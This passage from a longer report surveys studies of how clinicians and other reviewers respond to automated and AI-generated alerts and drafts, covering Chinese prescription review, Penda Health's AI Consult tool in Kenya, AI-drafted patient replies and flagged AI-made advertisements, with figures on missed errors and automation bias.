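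Other Chinese hospitals also review few prescriptions by hand. At a women's and children's hospital in Chengdu, the pharmacist review rate was 0.19% for outpatient and emergency prescriptions, according to *妇幼专科医院开展处方前置审核的实践与效果*. *A Survey of Prescription Errors in Paediatric Outpatients in Multi-Primary Care Settings* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in Guangzhou that also sets a short deadline, giving remote pharmacists 20 seconds to respond.

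Until the end of 2022, 12.63% of flagged inpatient orders at Zhongshan People's Hospital went through because the time for pharmacist review ran out. The hospital then began holding flagged orders at the nurses' station, which gave pharmacists longer to review them. This reduced the share to 2.25%, even though the number of orders pharmacists reviewed rose from 412 to 1,154 a month.

Holding an order is harder in a clinic, where the patient is waiting to pay, than on a ward. Still, at the children's hospital in Chongqing that Yang and colleagues studied, a physician who wants to keep an outpatient prescription despite a serious flag needs a pharmacist's approval. Four full-time pharmacists do this work. The average time from prescription to dispensing fell from 19.6 minutes in 2019, before the system was introduced, to 16.3 minutes in 2020. The pandemic may have shortened queues that year,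 but the average stayed at about 16 minutes through 2023, so the stricter rule does not seem to have made patients wait longer.

A Chinese expert consensus, *Information Audit of Outpatient and Emergency Prescriptions in Healthcare Institutions*, recommends that if a physician will not accept a pharmacist's objection, both must sign before the prescription goes ahead. The physician can still override the objection, but only with the pharmacist's signature rather than by writing a reason that nobody reads.

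### Does demanding a written reason help?

The Shanghai hospital issued 97% of the prescriptions for which physicians gave a written reason. Requiring a reason may still have led other physicians to revise their prescriptions instead, but the study cannot show this because it had no comparison group that could dismiss the same warnings without giving one.

Randomised trials have produced mixed results. In the Philadelphia painkiller trial, an alert that required an answer did no better than a passive one. Requiring clinicians to justify antibiotics for acute respiratory infections was more successful in a 2016 trial by Meeker, Linder and colleagues, *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% among these clinicians and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group, according to MDedge's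 *behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*. A systematic review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, puts the net reduction at 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). ECRI's *Stopping Behavioral Interventions May Cause Rebound in Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports that inappropriate prescribing increased after the interventions ended.

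*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes how the alert worked in the team's smaller pilot, which had found no significant effect. The alert summarised the guideline for the patient's diagnosis, asked clinicians for a justification in their own words, and told them that colleagues would see this text in the patient's record. If a clinician left the box empty, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician cancelled the antibiotic, no entry would appear.

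It probably matters whether clinicians expect someone to read their reasons, because they often treat a request for a reason as a formality. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians selected no reason for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which only restates that someone overrode the alert. They typed their own text in 13,461 cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter.

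The choice of drug may also matter. Guidelines advise against antibiotics for many respiratory infections, so it is hard to write an honest justification for prescribing them, but a patient on warfarin may really need a painkiller. Tang and colleagues do not report what the Shanghai physicians wrote, or whether the physicians expected anyone to read it.

### How one rule changed the number of flags

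A single dosing rule for mometasone furoate, a nasal spray, produced 37% of all interceptions in Shanghai. Children aged 3 to 11 should receive one spray in each nostril and adults two. The hospital's ordering software entered a default dose of "2", meaning two sprays per nostril, but the review software interpreted it as two sprays in total, the correct dose for a child. If a physician left the default in place for a child, the order was for double the recommended dose and the review software did not flag it.

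From January to March 2024, the software flagged two to four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of the spray. Pharmacists identified the mismatch and revised the rule on 15 April. The software flagged 1,799 such prescriptions in April and 3,022 in May, when they made up more than a quarter of all flags at the hospital. Physicians had presumably been making the same mistake just as often before the revision.

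Over the year, the spray drew 17,729 flags, and 15,113 of them led to an interception. The hospital's overall interception rate rose from 22% in March to 40% in May as the software began to catch this common, easily corrected mistake, so the rise does not show that physicians had become more willing to heed alerts. Without the spray, the interception rate for dose and frequency flags drops from 68% to 44%, the same as for flags about quantity. If all the spray flags were warnings, excluding them lowers the rate for warnings from 54% to about 43%. A correct default for children could have prevented most of the spray errors without any flag.

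Revising rules can also reduce the number of flags. *云浮市人民医院处方前置审核系统推行运行中的问题及优化实践效果分析* describes how Yunfu People's Hospital in Guangdong found and corrected defects in its rules over ten months. The share of outpatient prescriptions flagged fell from 33.5% to 17.7%, and physicians saw about 35,000 fewer flags over five months than in the earlier period. The share of flags that led to a prescription being stopped or changed rose from 11.25% to 22.28%. As a share of all prescriptions, these successful flags stayed about the same, at 3.8% before the revision and 3.9% after it.

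## An AI safety check in Kenyan clinics that clinicians must acknowledge

The hospitals in Philadelphia and Shanghai flagged orders with fixed rules, but Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and interrupts if it finds a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge the alert but can then carry on without changing anything. Here the AI flags a human's decision, so the case shows how people respond to warnings from an AI rather than warnings about an AI's answers.

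In a 2025 study, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors, especially after Penda fixed technical faults and coached them to act on the alerts. A randomised trial published in 2026 found better notes and treatment plans, but did not establish that patients had better outcomes.

### Green, yellow and red

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a one-year supervised internship. They treat every kind of illness, often with no specialist to consult. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

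Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the tool works. When a clinician finishes typing in a key field, such as the diagnosis or the medication, and moves on, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action:

- Green means no concern and appears as a check mark.
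- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing.

If the clinician then changes the decision, the model checks it again. A red alert is a soft alert, because the clinician has to acknowledge it but doesn't have to act on it. The warnings in Shanghai were stricter and required a revision or a written reason.

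OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a case in which a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult pointed out the anaemia and suggested looking for its cause and adding it to the treatment plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses.

Fixed rules can catch a problem like this only if someone has written a rule for it. Penda had introduced a rule-based system in 2019–2020. Within a year, the system and other work to improve quality helped raise adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. But the rules covered only some common conditions, and clinicians still made many errors in taking histories, diagnosing and treating.

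### How Penda designed the alerts

The first version of AI Consult, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. Any check that people must request has this weakness, because a clinician who is confident but wrong sees no reason to ask. Penda therefore made the second version run automatically.

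Penda first considered running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. The check instead runs as the clinician leaves each field, so the alert appears earlier, when the plan is easier to change.

Penda set the thresholds by writing instructions for the model, with examples of red, yellow and green cases for each part of the visit. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because later decisions depend on them. Early versions also showed red when a patient's history was incomplete. Those alerts were reasonable, but following them all would have meant taking much longer histories than was usual in the clinics, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It also stopped the tool from showing alerts when children had no blood pressure reading,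 since Penda does not routinely take one. Thresholds matter more when clinicians must acknowledge an alert, because they can't ignore a false positive.

Forced acknowledgement could also set off repeated alerts. Sometimes a red alert about an earlier field appeared while the clinician was typing in the next one. Acknowledging it made the software check the unfinished field. The model could then raise another red alert about the half-written text, which the clinician also had to acknowledge. Engineers fixed this by no longer letting an acknowledgement trigger a check.

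At first the software displayed nothing when the model flagged no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. The green mark solved this by showing that the check had finished.

### Acknowledged but not acted on

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. The model also checked the other clinicians' notes but the software hid the results, which let the researchers count the alerts those clinicians would have received. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the two groups they describe add up to 39,579.

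Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part was still red at the model's last check. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference to what they finally did.

A high rate could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and disagreed. Penda found that the volume of simultaneous requests had slowed the system, so some alerts arrived late, and that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. According to OpenAI, clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not realise how important the alerts were.

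In March, Penda began a coaching campaign. Managers and respected colleagues explained the tool, discussed real cases where an alert had improved care, and taught clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Penda also sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and showed which tenth of their peers it placed them in. Many were surprised by how they compared. The rate among clinicians with the tool fell to 20%, while the comparison group's rate stayed at about 40%.

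Coaching probably explains much of the improvement, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the technical repairs in February, when engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds and revised the model's instructions. By the end of the campaign, the most responsive tenth of clinicians left almost no visits in red, but the least responsive tenth had begun to leave more in red again.

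Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts over time. The share of their visits in which the first check of any part was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. The clinicians may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts. First alerts about treatment fell too, by 10 to 15 percentage points, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to fuller patient histories.

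### Fewer errors in the records

A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Their ratings are better evidence than the left-in-red rate, which relies on the model's judgement. The table shows how much lower the error rate was with the tool, before and after the coaching began. It also shows how often the physicians found an error when the model's final colour was red or green, including the hidden results.

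| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors, to end of February | Reduction in errors, March–April | Error rate, final red | Error rate, final green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 17% | 32% | 33% | 15% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 46% | 21% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 68% | 34% |

Before the coaching, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could have been due to chance. In March and April they were statistically significant (95% confidence intervals 7% to 24% for diagnosis and 7% to 18% for treatment). At those rates, Penda would avoid one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

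The colours gave information about diagnosis and treatment, but none about tests. Even so, the physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits that ended green. Clinicians who treat the green mark as approval could therefore miss many errors that the model also missed.

Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. This makes a real difference between the groups harder to detect, but is unlikely to create a false one when the raters don't know who had the tool. The physicians also saw only the records, which is a more serious weakness because a fuller note can make the same care look better. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study.

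Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If the average difference was similar, clinicians spent roughly 48 extra minutes for each treatment error they avoided, although that time also helped them avoid other errors.

OpenAI had a stake in the result. It made the model, funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. Seven of the paper's 18 authors worked there. Hiding the groups from the raters gives some protection against bias, but researchers with less to gain needed to test the findings.

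### Two deaths and ten other safety reports

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients whose clinicians had the tool and five about patients in the comparison group. There was one death in each group.

In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died. The model had raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the software hid them because the clinician did not have the tool. In the group with the tool, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first weeks of the study. The model had recommended rechecking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician missed those alerts or saw and rejected them, because the software did not yet display red alerts reliably or record acknowledgements.

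Penda's reviewers judged that following the alerts might have prevented or reduced harm in six of the 12 cases, three in each group. In three others, the tool was visible but did not suggest a safer course. One of those three involved a drug that doctors should not give in early pregnancy. In the last three cases, the deciding factor was missing information or a patient who left early. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but 12 reports are too few to rule out rare harms, and staff may not have reported every incident.

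### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial of whether the tool helped patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

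The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group a patient was in judged the reported events.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the control group. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the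 trial did not show a benefit or rule one out.

The records improved again. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they rated the diagnosis or the treatment plan as appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But narrower measures of care were similar in the two groups: correct use of antibiotics for fever, diagnosis of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients and could have missed moderate gains, but they are still a reason to doubt that care improved as much as the ratings of the notes did.

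The trial differed from the 2025 study in ways that may have weakened the tool's effect. The researchers added no incentives or enforcement to make clinicians act on the alerts, whereas Penda had pushed hard for this in March. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used the tool for weeks. If it had taught them to avoid mistakes, their patients would have benefited too. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time seen earlier may not be inevitable.

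### What the experts thought of the clinicians' choices

Six Kenyan family physicians examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. They were neutral about the rest.

The 92% is not the alerts' precision, because advice to ask another question can be safe even when the clinician has made no error. In the 2025 study, physicians checked the record for meaningful errors and found one in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert for treatment and 46% of those that ended with a red alert for diagnosis.

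The panel also judged whether each clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice was justified. It approved of 284 decisions and disapproved of 716. The counts in the trial's flow chart show how the verdicts varied:

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 (19.5%) | 180 (92%) |
| Followed partly | 573 (57.3%) | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow | 232 (23.2%) | 18 (8%) |

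About two-thirds of the 716 unfavourable verdicts concern clinicians who followed part of the advice, so the total does not mean that clinicians dismissed good advice in 72% of cases. An alert may contain several recommendations, and a clinician who adds a missing diagnosis but orders no further tests has followed only part of it. The panel evidently thought most clinicians should have done more.

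The panel's verdicts on rejected alerts are more worrying. It approved of only 8% of rejections, whereas reviewers in hospitals have often found that clinicians had good reasons for overriding alerts. Penda's alerts may have been better than typical drug alerts. The panel may also have judged some rejections too harshly, because it worked from records and didn't see the patient. Clinicians might have had good reasons that they didn't write down, and the reviewers, who saw the model's advice, could have been swayed by a persuasive explanation. The true share of reasonable rejections may therefore be higher than 8%, but it would have to be several times higher for most rejections to be reasonable.

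Penda leaves the final decision to clinicians partly so that they can reject bad advice. Evidence from the earlier, on-request version casts doubt on this safeguard. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits and judged 115 of the model's responses potentially harmful. Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of these (58%), but acted on beneficial advice in only 22% of cases. This gap may make their judgement look worse than it was, because in many of the cases with major safety concerns, the model had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, so the clinician could "adopt" the advice by doing nothing. The check still failed in these cases, since the clinician may become more confident in a wrong decision.

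### Why better decisions may not produce better outcomes

Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whether or not the clinician makes the best decision. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, trial researcher Alastair Denniston points out that many common conditions clear up on their own. Prescribing an antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the patient will probably feel better within 14 days anyway.

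A rough calculation shows how small the effect on patients could be. The 2025 results imply about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If, for illustration, one error in 50 led to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 patients. That is well within the trial's margin of uncertainty, which runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, or ten fewer per 1,000. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

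Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits, since treating anaemia or high blood pressure may prevent serious illness months or years later. Patients' reactions are not always a reliable sign of good care. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the inappropriate medicines.

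These explanations assume that the decisions improved. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments from a language model and revised the plan if they wished. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient and later compared the two plans without being told which had been revised.

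After reading the comments, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. But the physicians saw little improvement. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell 2.5 percentage points from 38%, diagnoses did not improve, and health workers ordered more tests of no clinical use.

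Academic doctors also reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, chosen mostly because the first plan looked harmful or the revision had changed it greatly. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. For the same patients, the physicians who had examined them found a drop of only 4 points, which could easily be chance. The academic doctors had more training and may have recognised long-term benefits that the physicians overlooked, especially for patients with high blood pressure. But they may also have favoured plans that read well even if they did not fit the patient.

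The Nigerian health workers had less training than Penda's clinical officers, and their tool commented on every plan instead of interrupting only for serious problems. Penda's gains may therefore have extended beyond the written notes, but the Nigerian results show that favourable reviews of notes and enthusiastic users are not enough to establish better care. Abaluck and colleagues also found that the health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but were barely better than chance at choosing those that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

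## Human sign-off on AI-written drafts

In the Kenyan clinics, a clinician wrote the notes and an AI checked them. Many hospitals have reversed these roles for messages from patients. A language model drafts the reply, and a clinician must approve it before the patient sees it. In a 2025 simulation, physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors that researchers had planted in such drafts. In a 2026 study of product advertisements, reviewers reported far more problems when a second AI flagged them first, but some of the flags they accepted may have been wrong.

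### How a draft becomes a reply

Patients write to their doctors through a portal, which is a hospital's secure website or app. Primary care physicians receive almost 50 such messages a day, according to Biro and Ratwani in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems already use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes.

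In a 2023 pilot at Stanford Health Care, software sorted each incoming patient message into one of four categories, such as test results or medications, and sent it to GPT-4 with details from the patient's record and the last clinic note. GPT-4 drafted a reply, which the clinician saw next to the message. The clinician could start from the draft or from a blank reply, and no reply reached the patient until the clinician sent it.

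This arrangement requires a clinician to review every draft, even if nothing looks wrong with it. Most drafts are probably fine, and the requirement gives the clinician no hint about which ones need close attention. Whether approving a draft at a glance satisfies a legal duty of human review depends on how the law defines adequate review.

### Four planted errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory tested how well physicians catch errors in these drafts. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained errors:

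- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to treat signs of a possible blood clot as urgent.
- One gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes that needs immediate treatment.

At least 13 of 20 physicians missed the error in each of four AI-written drafts, according to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only five caught the ketoacidosis error, and only one corrected all four drafts. Seven to nine physicians (35–45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others must have edited each draft but left the error in place or corrected it inadequately. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted those edited drafts as carefully reviewed.

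In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate. These ratings were reasonable for the typical draft, since 14 of the 18 had no planted error. But confidence in the typical draft does not help a physician find the bad ones, and Biro and colleagues suggest that the mostly sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant. If so, physicians could be even less vigilant with a model that errs less often.

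Biro and Ratwani offer other explanations. A physician who expects a stomach virus may read a draft about stomach viruses less critically, and seeing a plausible diagnosis on the screen makes it harder to think of a rarer one. The simulation could not test these explanations against each other. It also had no group of physicians who wrote replies without AI, so it doesn't show whether the drafts caused more errors than they prevented. Some of these physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. With only 20 participants, the measured miss rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate of about 41% to 85%.

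Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that reviewers catch most errors. These physicians caught about a third. In the earlier worked example, review at close to that rate prevents no more harm than a label. But the physicians had no flags, and might have caught more with them.

### What review costs in time

The first studies of AI-drafted replies in real clinics found little or no time saved. In the Stanford pilot, published in 2024, 162 clinicians had drafts available for some replies and used them for an average of 20% of those replies. An average reply took 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 seconds during it, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians still reported a lower mental workload, with the average score falling from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, although fewer than half of them answered both surveys.

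Clinicians at NYU saved about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, with AI drafts, but reviewing and editing might cancel out the gain, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them, and the time savings were inconsistent. Many clinicians, including those at Stanford, still felt that the drafts lightened their work.

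Longer documents take longer to correct. In another simulation that Biro and Ratwani describe, AI tools wrote 44 notes while pairs of people read scripts of real consultations aloud. Physicians then spent almost four and a half minutes correcting each note. The researchers found 127 errors in the notes, most often information that the AI had left out.

### What the Dartmouth team measured

In July 2026, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reported that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. The announcement describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. However, the researchers did not time anyone, and their hospital system does not use the tested models to answer live messages.

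The study behind the announcement, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimates how much a clinician would have to change an AI-written draft. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 144,000 of the conversations and built three test sets from the remaining 2,000. Each set contained 100 to 300 messages, some of them partly synthetic, with a reply written by a clinician.

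For each message, a language model compared an AI draft with the clinician's reply. It counted how much content matched (M), how much the clinician would have to add (A) and how much they would have to delete (D). The score equals 2M / (2M + A + D), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no match. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret it as the share of editing that the draft saves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given instructions on what good replies contain, scored highest at 0.26, and a small model trained on the team's data scored 0.25. The estimate that the best drafts would cut editing by about a quarter comes from these scores.

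The score measures how far a draft is from what a particular clinician would have written, and much of that distance may reflect taste rather than quality. In the same study, one clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when used as a draft for another, so a colleague's good reply would appear to need almost as much editing as the AI's.

Some differences between AI drafts and clinicians' replies matter for patients. Questions about symptoms appeared in 36% of clinicians' replies and 2% of replies from small models without special instructions or training. Medical assessments appeared in 34% of clinicians' replies and 89% of those models' replies. In one example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

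The estimate also assumes that clinicians edit a draft until it matches the reply they would have written, but the physicians in Biro's study often sent drafts unchanged. Reviewers may therefore spend less time on drafts than the Dartmouth score implies, though partly because they let errors through.

### Weighing minutes against missed errors

If a study measures only time, careless review will look efficient. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes dividing the time saved per task by the number of extra errors that get through per task. The result is a break-even point, and the tool is worthwhile only if a missed error takes less time than this to put right. Suppose, for illustration, that the 20 seconds saved per reply at NYU came with one extra serious error in every 1,000 replies. The break-even point would be 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours. Dealing with a missed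 case of ketoacidosis could easily take longer than that, even without counting the harm to the child.

Lijo also models how long a sensible reviewer should check. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, k the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the time to fix it, and C the time it costs later if the reviewer misses it. After V minutes of checking, the chance that an existing error is still undetected is e^(−V/k). Another minute is worth spending as long as it saves more than a minute of expected trouble. This leads to three results:

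- Checking is worthwhile only if q is above a threshold, k/(C − R). If k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and C is 600, the threshold is about 0.85%.
- Above the threshold, the best checking time is k multiplied by the natural logarithm of q divided by the threshold.
- A reviewer who checks for that long lets errors through at the threshold rate, whatever the value of q.

In this model, a better AI makes review faster but does not make the approved work more accurate until the AI's error rate falls below the threshold. An operator can reduce the number of errors that get through by making errors quicker to find, for instance by linking each claim in a draft to its source.

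The model also shows why trusting the AI too much looks efficient. With the same figures, a reviewer who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes per task but, if the true rate is high enough, loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each business brief. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment involved no human reviewers.

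### Advertisements flagged before review

An operator can help reviewers by running an automatic check on each draft before they see it. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, studied such a system at Anoki, a company that uses AI to make 15-second video advertisements from online product pages. The videos often contain errors in how the product looks, such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers or garbled text on a label.

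Several AI flaggers examine each advertisement. One of them compares every scene with the catalogue photos. A human reviewer then watches the video and answers six questions about the product, the rest of the scene, pronunciation, script, sound and captions. The reviewer must accept or reject every finding and can add problems the flaggers missed. Accepting a finding copies it into the reviewer's answer.

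In the main round, five of the company's reviewers checked 120 advertisements with the findings on screen. Two people later reviewed 60 of these advertisements, containing 280 scenes, with all findings hidden. One had taken part in the main round, and the other had never seen the advertisements.

The majority of reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of the scenes when the findings were visible. The two reviewers marked it wrong in 26% on average when the findings were hidden, a gap of 31 points after rounding (95% confidence interval 24 to 39). The reviewer who saw the advertisements both ways marked 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without them. That reviewer had seen the findings two weeks before viewing the advertisements without them, and any memory of the findings would probably have narrowed the gap.

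Rushing does not seem to explain the gap. A typical review took 2.9 minutes without findings and 4.1 minutes with them. But even when reviewers without findings took at least 4.1 minutes, they marked only 35% of scenes, while the main-round majority marked 65% on the same advertisements.

Fading attention may explain some of it. Without findings on screen, the reviewer who saw the advertisements both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20, while median review time fell from 4.4 to 1.5 minutes. With findings on screen, the same reviewer's marks stayed fairly steady. The other reviewer also sped up but kept marking about a third of the scenes, so this pattern may not be general.

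### Were the accepted flags right?

Reviewers made more marks with the findings, but this is an improvement only if the additional marks are correct. Reviewers accepted 75% of the product findings. To measure the flagger's precision, the researchers used 120 scenes from other advertisements, which people had labelled without seeing its output. The flagger marked 56 of these scenes, of which 26 were defective, a precision of 0.46. At first sight, this suggests that reviewers accepted many wrong findings.

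Agarwaal and colleagues point out that both figures could be right. A flagger's precision rises when more of the items it checks are defective, and the main round probably contained more defective scenes. The flagger marked 70% of the scenes in that round but only 47% of the separately labelled ones. Nobody independently labelled the main round's scenes, so the researchers acknowledge they cannot tell how many of the extra marks were correct or how much reviewers overtrusted the findings.

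A rough calculation shows that their explanation could account for the whole gap. On the labelled scenes, the flagger marked 90% of the defective scenes and 33% of the sound ones. If those rates also held in the main round, where it marked 70% of scenes, about 65% of the scenes would have been defective and about 84% of the flags would have been right. Reviewers who accepted 75% of the flags would then have been slightly too sceptical.

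The result is sensitive to the second rate, the share of sound scenes that the flagger marked. If it had marked half of them in the main round, only about 65% of its flags would have been correct, and reviewers would have accepted at least one wrong finding for every ten they saw. The true rate may well have been higher than 33%, because the researchers left out 26 probably hard scenes on which the labellers disagreed. But the labellers worked without flags and may have overlooked real defects. If they did, some flags counted as false were correct, and 0.46 is too low.

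Reviewers seem to have been selective about other findings. They rejected the findings on 153 of the 187 lines flagged for pronunciation. They accepted 90% of findings about garbled text, which is easy to check, but only 61% of those about a product's shape, colour, logo or markings. However, the reviewer who saw the advertisements both with and without the findings marked all seven flagged script lines when the findings were visible, but only one when they were hidden. Either the findings helped the reviewer notice six real problems, or the reviewer accepted them too readily.

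Biro's physicians missed errors that nobody had flagged. Flags reduce that risk for the errors they cover, but they create the opposite risk for reviewers like Anoki's, who may accept wrong flags and reject good work. Stricter flagging produces fewer wrong flags but misses more errors. At a higher threshold, 71% of the product flagger's flags on the labelled scenes would have been right, but it would have caught only 15 of the 29 defective scenes instead of 26.

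Agarwaal and colleagues prefer the lower threshold because a reviewer can reject a false flag with one click, but the reviewer must first recognise the mistake. Under its rules, the company rejects an advertisement that shows the product incorrectly in any scene, unless someone overrules the decision. Based on the reviewers' majority marks, 117 of the 120 advertisements would have been rejected on this ground alone, so each false flag that reviewers accept can lead the company to reject a usable advertisement.

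Flags can also draw attention away from everything else, so the company requires reviewers to answer the script question even when the flagger finds nothing wrong. In 60 of the 88 reviews where someone reported a script problem, the flagger had found nothing wrong.

### How wrong suggestions affect reviewers

Controlled experiments show more directly that people follow wrong advice from a machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammogram experiment mentioned earlier, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust them, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience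 helped, but not enough for a hospital to rely on it as a safeguard. Because the researchers chose the error rate, the experiment does not show how often radiologists would follow wrong suggestions in practice.

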